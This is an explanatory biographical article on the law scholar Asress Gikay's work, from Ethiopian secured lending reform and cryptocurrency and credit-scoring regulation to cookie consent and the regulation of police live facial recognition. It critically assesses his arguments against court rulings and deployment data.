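# Asress Adimi Gikay, AI law scholar at Brunel University London: career and ideas

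## Education, academic posts and teaching

Asress Adimi Gikay is a legal scholar who works on AI regulation, data protection and police use of facial recognition. His Brunel University London staff profile, *Dr Asress Gikay*, lists him as Senior Lecturer in AI, Disruptive Innovation and Law. He first worked on bankruptcy and secured lending in Ethiopia, then on cryptocurrency and credit scoring, and later on facial recognition and the European Union's AI legislation.

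### Degrees and posts

Gikay earned an LLB at Addis Ababa University, then master's degrees in law (LLMs) at Central European University (CEU) and the International University College of Turin, and then an SJD, a research doctorate in law, at CEU. *The Reluctance of Civil Law Systems in Adopting the UCC Article 9* (Gikay and Stănescu, 2017) gives the fullest list of these degrees in an author note.

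Gikay wrote his CEU master's thesis, *The Role of Workouts under the US and the Ethiopian Bankruptcy Law* (2011), under the supervision of Tibor Tajti, a specialist in secured lending. It compared how the United States and Ethiopia treat workouts, in which a struggling debtor and its creditors agree on new payment terms among themselves. Gikay argued that under US law, a court should decline a bankruptcy petition if the parties already have an effective workout. Ethiopian law had no rules to encourage workouts. Its closest equivalent was "composition", a tightly regulated payment proposal that a judge has wide discretion to confirm or reject. Gikay worried that Ethiopian judges would measure any private workout against the composition rules and refuse to enforce it if it fell short.

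He therefore wanted the revised commercial code to mention workouts explicitly and regulate them in detail, partly because he thought Ethiopian courts, unlike American ones, could not fill the gap by setting precedents. That claim looks overstated, since a 2005 proclamation makes certain interpretations by Ethiopia's Federal Supreme Court binding on all lower courts, as Gikay (2017) himself pointed out six years later in *Rethinking Ethiopian Secured Transactions Law through Comparative Perspective*.

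By the time of that 2017 article he had the SJD and was working on a second doctorate, a PhD at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. His subject changed there. In an author note to *Regulating Decentralized Cryptocurrencies under Payment Services Law* (Gikay, 2018), he gave his current focus as consumer protection in digital financial services and thanked Giovanni Comandé of Sant'Anna for his insights. He was still signing as a PhD researcher in *European Consumer Law and Blockchain based Financial Services* (Gikay, 2019). His PhD is dated 23 June 2020. The thesis deals with automated credit scoring in the EU and the United States, where software is used to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan.

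Gikay and Stănescu edited *Discrimination, Vulnerable Consumers and Financial Inclusion*, a collection of essays on access to financial services that Routledge published in hardback on 29 December 2020. The notes on the editors list him as a Lecturer at Brunel who researches AI, law and ethics. The same note appears in the 2023 paperback, so it cannot be used to date his move to Brunel. A byline of 2 June 2023 lists him as Senior Lecturer. His author notes and staff profile do not give the years of his LLB, Turin LLM and SJD, the subject of his SJD, any teaching post before Brunel, or the dates when he joined the university and was promoted.

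### Secured lending in Ethiopia

A secured transaction is a loan backed by the borrower's property, which the lender may take if the borrower does not pay. In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs such loans when the property is not land. All fifty states have adopted the code, a model statute first published in 1952.

Article 9 is based on the functional approach, which applies a legal rule according to what a transaction does, whatever the parties call it. For example, a seller may deliver a machine on credit and keep ownership until the buyer has paid. The retained ownership serves as collateral, because the seller can take the machine back if the buyer defaults. Article 9 therefore treats the seller as a secured lender, even though the contract is written as a sale, with no loan or pledge. The seller has to file a public notice, much as a bank would,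 so that other lenders can find out about the existing claim on the machine.

The approach does not cover every consignment, an arrangement in which an owner leaves goods with a dealer to sell. Article 9 applies if the dealer appears to own the goods, because a lender could easily accept them as collateral by mistake. If third parties know that the dealer sells other people's goods, Article 9 does not apply, since nobody needs the extra protection.

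In what Gikay and Stănescu call the unitary model, one set of rules covers all these devices. They contrast it with the fragmented model of France, Germany, Italy and, despite its common-law tradition, the UK. In these countries, different statutes set different rules for creating, registering and enforcing each device, and some devices that in practice secure a debt fall outside secured transactions law.

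Ethiopia's law was fragmented. Its core was the Civil Code of 1960, which drew on the French code, and other rules were in the Commercial Code and in later statutes on warehouse receipts, bank mortgages and leasing. Ethiopia had not overhauled these rules, as France did with its own in 2006 and 2011, even though it had gone through seventeen years of command economy since 1960 and had started to privatise state firms. In the 2017 article, Gikay argued that the growing private sector needed credit, especially because the country had no stock exchange, and that lenders charge less when they have a dependable claim on collateral. He recommended Article 9 as the model, with adjustments, because of its unitary concept and its floating lien, a claim over a changing pool of assets such as a shop's stock. He rejected English law as inefficient and noted that some countries had switched from it to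 the American model.

Article 9 is an American statute from a common-law system, where judges make law through precedent, while Ethiopia has a civil-law tradition of comprehensive codes. Gikay sided with the scholars who find that borrowed law works if the receiving country adapts it. Some comparative lawyers disagree, holding that law grows out of a particular culture and cannot be moved. He answered them mostly with examples: Poland and Hungary had borrowed from Article 9, and Louisiana, the American state with a civil-law tradition, had adapted it to its own system. He also conceded that experts dispute whether secured lending raises efficiency overall, since it puts secured lenders ahead of people such as accident victims, who never chose to become creditors.

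The article cited Malawi's 2013 reform as a warning. The reform required an electronic register of collateral in a country where about one million of more than 16 million people had internet access. Gikay blamed a habit of exporting "one-size fits all" templates.

Ethiopia then got a draft law of its own, built on Article 9 with the support of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's investment arm. In July 2018 Gikay published an analysis that called the draft "ill-suited" to local conditions and urged parliament to delay it. His reasons were specific:

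- The draft provided only for electronic registration. World Bank figures for 2014 put 71 million Ethiopians without electricity. New York still accepted paper filings, and Ontario had run paper and electronic systems side by side for decades.
- It covered movable property only. Article 9 leaves out land because American states follow conflicting theories of what a mortgage is. Ethiopia has a single national mortgage law, so the drafters had copied an American exception without the American reason for it.
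- It applied to "commercial consignment" and "charge", terms that neither the draft nor the rest of Ethiopian law defined, and its unclear provisions on floating security invited expensive litigation.
- It let a lender seize collateral after default, and let the registry office order the police to help, with no judge to check either.

The first objection is persuasive on electricity but less so on communications, where Gikay relied on a report from 2010. The last is the most serious, and grew out of his work with Stănescu. American law lets a lender repossess property without going to court, but only "without breach of peace", a standard that courts have developed case by case to protect debtors. Gikay and Stănescu had compared the United States with the UK, Hungary, Romania and two international instruments. They found that continental European lawmakers accept some form of private repossession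 but are reluctant to adopt the American standard, and tend to modify or replace it. In their view, the substitutes make lenders' rights less certain and may expose consumers to abuse. The Ethiopian draft was a stark example, because it gave lenders the American power to repossess without the accompanying protection for debtors.

Gikay also objected to the drafting process. The National Bank of Ethiopia sent its request for comments to associations of bankers, lawyers and microfinance institutions, and he obtained the draft from an informant. He accused the IFC of deliberate secrecy in its own interest. His evidence was circumstantial, namely that the IFC invests in businesses such as leasing and hotels and so would benefit from laws that favour creditors.

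Gikay mostly did not contradict himself between 2017 and 2018. He still thought the functional approach took Ethiopian law in the right direction, and he was criticising the kind of unadapted copy he had warned against. But his 2017 recommendation had been too easy to make because, for lack of space, he had set aside how to organise the register, how lenders enforce their rights and how to protect consumers when they do. A year later, he found much of the draft inadequate on those matters. The earlier article makes a decent case for Article 9's concepts but gives legislators rather little guidance on what a country needs before the whole system will work.

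Ethiopia enacted the law in 2019 as the Movable Property Security Rights Proclamation. In his book-length commentary, *Ethiopian Law of Security Rights in Movable Property*, Gikay (2021) commended the reform for replacing an obsolete regime but argued that several provisions did not fit Ethiopian conditions and others were hard to interpret. According to the official account, the law followed a guide from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. Gikay traced it mainly to Article 9 and therefore wanted Ethiopian judges and lawyers to learn from American experience with the rules. His last chapter proposes separate legislation against abusive debt collection.

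He was harsher in an op-ed after the book. He complained that the law was written as if for a country more technologically advanced than New York. He contrasted its repossession rules with Louisiana's, which allow the practice only for motor vehicles and only after advance notice, and he called for a revision with wide public consultation. Gikay acknowledged that there was not enough data to judge how accessible the new register was, so the exclusion of rural borrowers was still a prediction. He also wrote that debtors had no legal way to challenge misconduct during a repossession, which is hard to reconcile with his book, where he sets out remedies for a secured creditor's breach of duty.

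### Teaching and public commentary

Gikay leads three modules at Brunel. "AI, Law and Ethics" and "Privacy and Data Protection" are for master's students, and "AI, Data and Law" is for LLB undergraduates. Brunel lists only the modules' titles, but these match his research since Pisa fairly closely, and none concerns secured lending. He also belongs to the university's Center for AI: Social and Digital Innovation.

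He writes for general readers more than most commercial lawyers do. The earliest pieces that Brunel University London lists are from the winter of 2021–22 and concern data protection, including facial recognition in schools and cookie consent banners. For one of these, in The Conversation, he looked at 50 well-known websites and concluded that most were gathering data illegally. From November 2022 he wrote mainly about police use of facial recognition, in The Conversation, the Guardian and the trade publication Policing Insight, and he debated its regulation on BBC News. He then turned to AI legislation, praising the British approach in a June 2023 article and discussing the shortcomings of the European one in EUobserver in September 2024.

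### Three texts behind the later work

Much of what Gikay has published since his doctorate concerns two EU regulations and one British policy paper.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the conditions under which organisations may collect and use personal data. It has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Its provisions on automated decision-making make it relevant to *The American Way* (Gikay, 2021), an article on credit scoring.

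The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties for AI systems by category of risk, from bans on a few uses to few or no obligations for most. Its standards are similar for every sector, and Gikay advises the UK not to rush to follow it, according to Brunel University London's *New study*.

The UK AI white paper is the British government's 2023 plan for existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision. It did not create a new AI regulator, and at first regulators had no legal duty to follow the principles.

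## Applying existing law to cryptocurrency and credit scoring

Gikay came to AI through consumer finance. He worked first on secured lending, then on cryptocurrency, his main subject in 2018 and 2019, and later on credit scoring. Secured lending and credit scoring both deal with the risk that a borrower will not repay. When he turned to cryptocurrency, ordinary people were putting money into products that European regulators had mostly just warned them about. He asked how much of the problem existing law already covered, and later asked the same about credit scoring.

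### The functional approach to interpretation

Gikay explains what he calls the functional approach to legal interpretation most fully in the 2019 article on blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin run. When a new technology raises a legal question, he wants courts and regulators to ask what the new transaction does, then apply the rules for older transactions that do the same thing. He supports new legislation only if the differences make the old rules ineffective.

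Gikay's argument rests on technology neutrality, the principle that legal rules should apply whatever technology is used. He takes two senses of the term from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses: law should not unfairly favour one technology over another, and it should keep working as technology changes. He relies mostly on the second sense. Moses also warned that legislators cannot foresee enough to write future-proof wording, so courts and agencies have to do some of the adapting. Gikay agrees, which helps explain why he criticises regulators so strongly.

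Gikay connects the approach with Article 9, the American law of secured lending that he had recommended to Ethiopia, and presents that law as the clearest statutory expression of the idea. But Article 9 specifies which function judges should look for, namely securing a debt. Regulators reading EU banking law have no such instruction and must decide which features of a transaction matter, which leaves much more room for argument.

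He did have a good precedent from the European Court of Justice. David Hedqvist, a Swede who wanted to set up a business exchanging bitcoin for ordinary money, asked whether he would owe value added tax. EU law exempted dealings in currency used as legal tender, which bitcoin was not. In 2015 the court exempted him anyway, reasoning that the parties accepted bitcoin as a means of payment.

### Where blockchain fits existing law and where it does not

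In 2013 the European Banking Authority warned consumers that no specific law protected them if a cryptocurrency exchange went out of business. In 2017 the EU's securities regulator cautioned investors about initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling newly created digital tokens, and suggested that some were unregulated. Gikay thought both regulators had overstated the uncertainty. People were leaving money with an intermediary, buying investments and accepting standard contracts, and the EU already had rules for all of these. In his view, regulators had failed to enforce those rules or even explain how they applied.

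Existing law needed little interpretation in some cases. Coinbase, a large exchange, required customers to take disputes above £5,000 to arbitration in London. This term had nothing to do with blockchain, and EU law does not let a trader force a consumer into arbitration before a dispute arises.

Deposit insurance was harder, and Gikay called the functional approach a convenient tool for it. When a bank fails, EU law guarantees each depositor up to €100,000. The guarantee covers "credit institutions", which take deposits or other repayable funds from the public and also grant credit. Cryptocurrency exchanges hold customers' money but do not lend. Gikay proposed extending the term "funds" to cryptocurrencies designed as alternative money and disregarding the lack of lending, because exchanges control customers' money much as banks do and are more likely to lose it. He thought a guideline from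 regulators would be enough.

This is reasonable as policy but strained as an interpretation of existing law. Gikay acknowledged an EBA survey in which member states treated taking deposits and granting credit as joint requirements. He also cited Malta, which had widened its definition of funds to include virtual assets. But Malta did so by passing a statute in 2018, not by reading an old rule functionally.

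American securities law is better evidence for his view. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied a 1946 Supreme Court test to tokens, under which an investment is a security if the buyer puts money in a common enterprise and expects to profit solely from other people's efforts. Tokens that promised a share of profits met this test, so their sellers had to follow securities law, and Congress did not need to legislate. Gikay argued that similar tokens could fall under EU rules on prospectuses, the documents that companies must publish when they offer securities to the public. The EU adopted a dedicated crypto-asset regulation in 2023, but tokens that count as financial instruments remain under the older securities rules, much as he had recommended.

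He illustrates the method's limit with a direct bitcoin payment. The EU's payment services directive requires a provider to have clear lines of responsibility and makes it liable for charges and interest if a payment is late or fails. When one person sends bitcoin directly to another, strangers' computers validate the transfer, but their owners have no duty to do so, and the sender has nobody to complain to if it stalls. Using an exchange only partly solves this, because final settlement still happens on the blockchain.

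No interpretation of the directive can create the provider that cryptocurrency payment systems lack, so Gikay wants the law to require these systems to have a central body. That would remove the decentralization that bitcoin's designers cared about most. The requirement is also in some tension with technology neutrality, though he could fairly reply that every other payment system needs someone in charge too.

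### The thesis on credit scoring

In his PhD thesis, *Automated Consumer Credit Scoring in the European Union and the United States* (Gikay, 2020), Gikay complained that legal scholars were proposing unrealistic or drastic solutions without first checking what consumer credit law already offered. He also criticized them for lumping together automated decisions that raise different policy concerns.

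Gikay's thesis starts from the presumption that law is technology neutral and can adapt. One reason he gives is that consumer finance law already has useful, though limited, tools, which make lenders disclose information, promote financial literacy and restrict what the parties can agree to. The other is that the law requires lenders to use accurate data and not to discriminate, and American authorities were already applying those standards to automated scores.

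From there he proposes six elements of regulation:

- Regulators should take technology neutrality as their starting point.
- They should treat different areas of automated decision-making separately.
- They should distinguish deterministic scoring, where the software follows fixed rules, from machine-learning scoring, where it finds patterns in past data and builds its own model.
- They should distinguish between types of consumer credit.
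- Legislators should create rules for disclosing algorithms that trade secret law protects.
- Auditors should check algorithms before lenders use them.

Gikay distinguishes between kinds of software and between kinds of credit. On that basis, he would ban machine-learning scoring for credit of high social and economic significance and allow it for small, less important loans.

His reason is that complete transparency, explainability and auditability may be unattainable for machine learning. Existing credit law depends on somebody being able to reconstruct a decision. A lender cannot give an applicant the real reason for a refusal if it does not know why its model produced a low score. An auditor who cannot trace how the model combines its data will struggle to rule out discrimination, and the applicant will struggle to show that an error caused the refusal. All of them can work through a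 calculation based on fixed rules, but not one made by a sufficiently complex model. Gikay accepts the risk of using such a model only where a wrong decision does less damage.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because a lender may understand its algorithm and still refuse to show it to anyone. Gikay wants rules that make protected algorithms available for scrutiny, but he opposes forcing businesses to disclose them without legal protection, since competitors could copy the work and companies would have less reason to innovate. Relying on an economic analysis of patents, he also rejects a mandatory patent regime, in which companies would publish their algorithms in return for a temporary monopoly. He therefore needs some form of controlled disclosure, which would help with secrecy but not with a model that its own developers cannot explain.

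The ban is hard to reconcile with the rest of the thesis, in which Gikay criticises other scholars for proposing drastic remedies. It is itself drastic, and it targets a particular technology. He can reply that neutrality was only his starting point, and that he departed from it where the old rules stopped working. The exception for small loans is harder to defend, because the size of a loan is a poor guide to how much the borrower needs an explanation. A few hundred pounds can matter a great deal to someone who is behind on the rent, and people in that position are probably the least able to challenge an unexplained refusal.

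### Comparing Europe and America

Gikay posted the first version of *The American Way* in August 2020, seven weeks after the date of his PhD. The paper addresses a narrower dispute about whether the United States should adopt rules similar to Article 22 of the GDPR for credit scoring, as some scholars wanted. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them.

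Gikay replied that they had assumed, without testing it, that American credit law could not handle new technology and that the GDPR's provisions actually protected people. He compared statutes, enforcement cases and evidence about consumer behaviour, and concluded that American and European borrowers had similar protection. The main American statutes were the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, both from the 1970s.

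He also drew on the Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to American companies. The US Department of Commerce had refused to include the GDPR's principles on automated decisions. The European Commission accepted this because American law already protected people from adverse decisions in areas such as credit. In July 2020 the European Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of the arrangement. Gikay pointed out that the judges objected to American state surveillance, so the ruling did not show that American credit law was weak.

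The thesis's ban does not appear in the article's abstract or introduction, where Gikay sets out his main claims. He was still not optimistic about the technology. A late section is headed "Machine Learning Consumer Credit Scoring--A Dead End", and he writes in the abstract that neither legal system is equipped for unpredictable and unexplainable algorithms. But there he recommends the risk-based approach of the EU's draft AI Act, which also provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. He does so even though he thought the draft changed little for credit scoring. So within about a year, the ban had at least stopped being his main conclusion.

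A later European case tests his low opinion of the GDPR. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a woman her score and a broad outline of how it worked, but withheld the specific data as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it, because the bank made the final decision on her loan. The European Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. According to Moloney's *Navigating the Crossroads* (2024), the court held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its score.

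The ruling makes the GDPR stronger than it appeared when Gikay wrote, and to that extent it weakens his argument. But it also somewhat supports his method, because the judges looked at how the score affected the applicant and did not accept SCHUFA's description of it as mere preparation for the bank's decision.

### Does existing credit law do enough?

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, is much less confident than Gikay in anti-discrimination law, one of the bodies of law he relies on. In *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (Langenbucher, 2022), she argues that both European and American anti-discrimination law have fundamental difficulties with algorithms. The usual legal inquiry is whether the lender refused a person because of her sex or ethnicity. But a model that never receives that information can still treat one group worse, because other data stand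 in for it. As Langenbucher notes on Oxford Law Blogs (2023), lenders can draw on details as remote as the number of typos in a text message. Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data does not help much if the model can reconstruct it from hundreds of such details.

This is a serious problem for the thesis. American authorities can apply discrimination law to automated scores, as Gikay says, but a rejected applicant may still have little chance of proving her case. He partly concedes this when he writes that neither legal system is ready for machine learning. He and Langenbucher both look to financial regulation for solutions, but she wants regulators to control the quality of models and data. That seems better than the thesis's ban, because she points out that broader data and better models can identify creditworthy people whom traditional scores miss. A ban covering the most important loans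 would shut those people out of them.

Aggarwal reaches a similar conclusion about the UK in *The Norms of Algorithmic Credit Scoring* (2021), arguing that existing data protection and consumer credit rules are inadequate and that the law should limit the data lenders may use. Such limits would work even if nobody could explain the model, although a lender with less data may overlook more people who would have repaid.

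Gikay's position in *The American Way* has some recent support from a similar post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026). The post proposes that Britain give everyone who is refused credit a right to specific reasons, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The proposal is modelled on the notice that American lenders must already send, and it favours consumer protection law over data protection law. But Britain would have to adopt the right first, so Gikay's argument that existing law is enough works better for the United States than for Britain, where he now teaches.

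### Cookie consent on 50 websites

In early 2022 Gikay turned to cookie consent, where he thought the law was clear but companies were not following it. Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, and some track browsing for advertising. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for tracking. Under the GDPR, that consent must be specific, informed, unambiguous and freely given, through some positive action. In 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

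Many websites then switched to a banner with an "accept" button and put the option to refuse in a second window. In December 2021 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for this. Gikay (2022) summed up its reasoning as "two clicks are too many". If accepting takes one click and refusing takes two, the design pushes people towards accepting, so their consent is not free. The authority cited an experiment in which 93.1% of users accepted without opening the second window.

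Gikay then looked at the banners on 50 well-known websites, which he said he had chosen at random, and published the results as *Cookies* in The Conversation:

| Apparent compliance with EU and UK law | Websites | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 15 | 30% | eBay, BBC |
| Not compliant | 32 | 64% | Google, Facebook, Twitter, Ryanair |
| Unclear or borderline | 3 | 6% | Spotify |

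eBay put "accept" and "decline" in the same banner. Twitter merely announced that anyone using the site agreed to its cookies. The BBC made refusing harder than accepting but let people browse without doing either. Spotify did the same, except that its banner covered half the screen, which Gikay thought might amount to coercion.

As that last distinction suggests, the count depends on his judgement. He does not say what list he drew the websites from, and nobody else appears to have checked his classifications. The French decision bound the two companies only in France, so he was predicting what other authorities would decide when he applied its reasoning to the rest of the EU and the UK. The GDPR's wording made this a sensible prediction, but "illegally" in his headline is firmer than "appear to comply" in his text.

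The University of Amsterdam's *Control your cookies* (2024) reports a study in which 56% of websites still had no reject button, which broadly fits his result. Of the sites the researchers could test, 65% ignored users who refused, a larger problem that can't be seen by looking only at banners.

Gikay blamed weak enforcement, as he had with cryptocurrency. The Dutch authority had 9,800 unresolved privacy complaints at the end of 2020. He called for more money for regulators, public information campaigns and more specific rules on what a consent window should look like. The last proposal is the least convincing. In *Ban Cookie Banners*, Klonick (2025) argues for getting rid of the banners because they wear people down and make surveillance seem normal. A survey that Gikay cited a month before his own study supports her argument, since only 13% of Europeans said they read online privacy policies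 in full.

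## Incremental regulation of police facial recognition

Gikay's earliest writing on facial recognition was also about consent. In *On Facial Recognition Technology in Schools, Power Imbalance and Consent* (Gikay, 2023), a post he first published in the winter of 2021–22, he criticised European regulators for keeping the technology out of schools. A Swedish school board had used it to take attendance and estimated that it would save 17,280 hours a year. French schools wanted to use it to control entry, and nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, wanted to use it to speed up canteen payments.

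The schools relied on explicit consent, one of the few grounds on which the GDPR lets an organisation process biometric data (bodily measurements that identify a person). The Swedish regulator rejected this ground because a school has power over its pupils, and a French court was not satisfied that pupils could consent freely. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) urged the North Ayrshire schools to use something "less intrusive", and they paused their use of facial recognition.

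Gikay replied that unequal power should not automatically void consent. Under the GDPR, regulators must consider whether consent was free in the specific situation, so in his view a school should have the chance to show that its power made no difference. This is a fair reading of the text, but schools would find that very difficult to prove. Gikay acknowledged that North Ayrshire had tried to get consent directly from a 12-year-old. The ICO later found the consent there invalid, partly because of the power imbalance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *ICO takes action on facial recognition in schools* (2023). Gikay also complained that big technology companies collect far more data about children and meet less resistance, but this is a better argument for stricter enforcement against those companies than for leniency towards schools.

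### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with stored images. The police first compile these images into a watch list and put a camera on a marked van or a pole. They do not ask passers-by for individual consent. The software finds each face in the live feed, measures features such as the width of the nose and the depth of the jaw, and compares the result with the watch list. The software gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1.

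If a score reaches a threshold, the system alerts an operator, who notifies an officer on the street. That officer decides whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a threshold of 0.64. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the police want.

Retrospective facial recognition works on a stored image after the event, such as a still from a shop's camera. Most of the American wrongful arrests cited in this debate involve this kind. In one case, New Jersey police jailed Nijeer Parks, a Black man, for 11 days.

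### The case against a ban

Gikay first opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition in a November 2022 article for The Conversation, reprinted as *LFR* (Gikay, 2022). He was responding to an audit by Evani Radiya-Dixit at the University of Cambridge, which criticised British police trials for a "lack of robust redress" and called for a broad ban. He accepted that the software made more mistakes with women and Black and Asian people, and that a government could use it against protesters, but argued that it could also help the police find terrorists and missing children.

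He added that people who tolerate CCTV and corporate tracking are inconsistent if they worry about LFR. This argument is weak because an ordinary camera only records a crowd, while LFR can pick out a named person in it.

Gikay's alternative to a ban was fairly strict. He wanted a statute, a watch list limited to people suspected of crimes with a maximum sentence of about three years or more, and approval of every deployment by a court or similar body. He also wanted the law to require developers to train the software on sufficiently diverse faces.

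A year later he no longer asked for a statute or for a court to approve every deployment. Gikay (2023), in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, published in the Cambridge Law Journal, builds his case on four premises:

1. LFR helps the police find people they would otherwise miss.
2. British police use has not caused serious documented harm.
3. Existing law on human rights, data protection, equality and civil liability covers most of the risks.
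4. The remaining gaps are mostly about police discretion, which national policies or secondary legislation can limit.

Gikay concludes that Britain should neither ban live facial recognition nor overhaul the law. He calls his approach incrementalism, by which he means adjusting existing law step by step as evidence of a technology's risks and harms appears.

Incremental regulation, as Gikay describes it, has four elements. The first is sectoralism, which means that policing gets its own rules and regulators. The second is reliance on existing legal frameworks, the approach he had already taken to cryptocurrency and credit scoring. The third is evidence-based regulation, which responds to actual harm rather than conjecture. The fourth is flexibility, which favours codes and guidance that regulators can change quickly. Even where existing law and new guidance fall short, Gikay would accept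 a new statute only if the risk had realistically been shown to materialise. He found the same four elements in the UK AI white paper.

His main precedent is the American credit law he defended in *The American Way*. In 2017, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it to fine Conduent $1.1 million for errors in automated credit reports. The comparison is imperfect because American regulators had detailed statutes on credit reporting to extend, while British police using live facial recognition rely largely on general powers. Waiting for evidence before making a rule also means some people suffer the harm first, and much of the evidence has to come from the police themselves.

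Although Gikay favours incremental regulation, he thinks a major new law may be necessary for the developers of live facial recognition. No existing framework makes them meet standards on bias or explainability, so there are no such rules to adjust.

### What the courts decided

Ed Bridges brought the first British case on LFR, against South Wales Police. Both courts that heard it accepted that scanning his face interfered with his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Such interference is permitted only if it is in accordance with the law, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. In 2019 the Divisional Court found that the police met all these conditions and that LFR needed no new legislation.

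The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020. It accepted that the deployments were proportionate but found that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to put the cameras. One watch list category was simply "other persons where intelligence is required". The court also held that the force had not properly assessed the data protection risks or done everything reasonable to check the software for racial or gender bias.

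Gikay reads the judgment as faulting the police's policies, not the technology or the lack of a statute. The courts accept published codes and local policies as part of the "law" that Article 8 requires, so the police could fix the problem by rewriting their policies. South Wales Police and the Met then did so, adding a closed list of the categories of people who can be put on a watch list.

This is the strongest part of his argument, and a later judgment supports it. In April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court upheld the Met's September 2024 policy (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). It rejected the claim that officers still had too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use live facial recognition (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). The claimants planned to appeal.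 Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, cautions that they had framed the challenge narrowly and that it left significant questions open.

Gikay is less convincing when he cites the Court of Appeal's ruling on bias as proof that equality law works. South Wales Police had been using live facial recognition since 2017, and it took a private citizen's legal challenge and two court hearings to establish that its checks were inadequate.

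The Ryder Review, an independent legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder, recommended in 2022 that the police stop using LFR until Parliament passed a comprehensive statute. Gikay objected that supporters of a moratorium often relied on errors in commercial software that guesses a person's gender, rather than on harm from British policing. His objection is a decent answer to the demand for a pause, but it gives no reason for Parliament to stay out of the matter.

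### What the deployment figures show

Gikay uses several sets of police figures:

| Force and period | Deployments | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 2017 | 13 | 15 arrests |
| Met, February 2020 to July 2022 | 9, one of which failed | 9 arrests or other disposals |
| South Wales, 2022 | 1 | 2 arrests or other disposals |
| Met, April to June 2023 | 8 | 5 correct alerts and 2 arrests from about 97,000 faces |

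These numbers show that LFR sometimes leads the police to people they are looking for, but not how many of those people the police would have found anyway, what else the officers could have done with the time, or whether the arrests led to convictions. They also leave out the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. In a November 2023 blog post, Gikay also cites a reported 450 arrests by South Wales Police in 2018, thirty times the 2017 figure, but does not explain the increase.

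The totals have since grown, and the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* reports that the Met recorded 962 arrests through LFR between September 2024 and September 2025. That makes it hard to call the technology useless, but the number still comes with no figure for comparison.

The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls police live facial recognition (LFR) "over 85% inaccurate" because it divides false alerts by all alerts. Gikay prefers to count only the people whom officers stopped. He applies this method to a study of six Met deployments by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, two of the best-known academic critics of police LFR. The system produced 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 and stopped 22 people, eight of whom were correctly identified. The success rate is therefore 19% if all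 matches are counted and 36% if only stops are.

His measure makes sense for assessing harm, since an alert that an officer discards affects nobody. But he calls the outcome "a good result" even though nearly two thirds of the people stopped were not the ones the police wanted.

### Bias, mistakes and the critics

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) published a test of the Met's software, with 400 volunteers in an estimated crowd of 130,000. Gikay (2025), in *Policing Facial Recognition*, gives the false matches for Black and white people at different thresholds:

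| Threshold | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

Fussey and Murray argue that a test with no false matches at a threshold of 0.64 cannot show that the system is unbiased at that threshold. Gikay answers that the disparity declined steadily as the threshold rose, so it is reasonable to conclude that the system works well at 0.64. Fussey and Murray have the stronger argument. The figures show that errors become rare as the threshold rises, but not that they become evenly shared, because at 0.58 and 0.60 every false match in the table was of a Black person. The practical stakes are smaller, however, if the Met keeps the threshold high. According to Gikay, the Met misidentified eight people between January and August 2025 and arrested none of them.

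A mistaken match may cause harm even without an arrest. LFR misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on a watch list. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* describes how officers in central London stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson was one of the claimants in the 2026 case. Gikay mentioned the pending case in 2025 but stressed that the official record contained no false arrest. His theory depends on evidence of harm, and false arrests alone are too narrow a measure of it.

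Gikay's own analysis partly supports the Cambridge audit's complaint about redress. He finds that a claim for misuse of private information would probably fail if the police had not disclosed the data to anyone, and that data protection claimants struggle to prove distress. The Human Rights Act gives claimants a better route, but a person who was stopped for ten minutes is unlikely to go to court over it.

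Gikay's argument about consent is stronger. Fussey, Murray and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, the other claimant in the 2026 case, object that people cannot meaningfully refuse a scan. Gikay points out that the official code on surveillance cameras likens the consent it requires to "policing by consent", which means the public's general acceptance of police authority and has never required each person to agree to each operation.

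Murray also warned that LFR might keep people away from the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival. Gikay called this implausible because an estimated two million people came. The attendance figure doesn't count people who stayed at home, but Gikay is right that Murray's prediction needed evidence too.

Gikay answers critics who call LFR Orwellian by saying that people once said the same of CCTV. In 2002 Simon Davies, then head of the campaign group Privacy International, called a poster advertising cameras on London buses "acutely disturbing", and the public has since accepted them. Privacy International (2026) now runs a campaign about facial recognition called "The End of Privacy in Public". Public acceptance of cameras that cannot recognise anyone does little to answer its concern.

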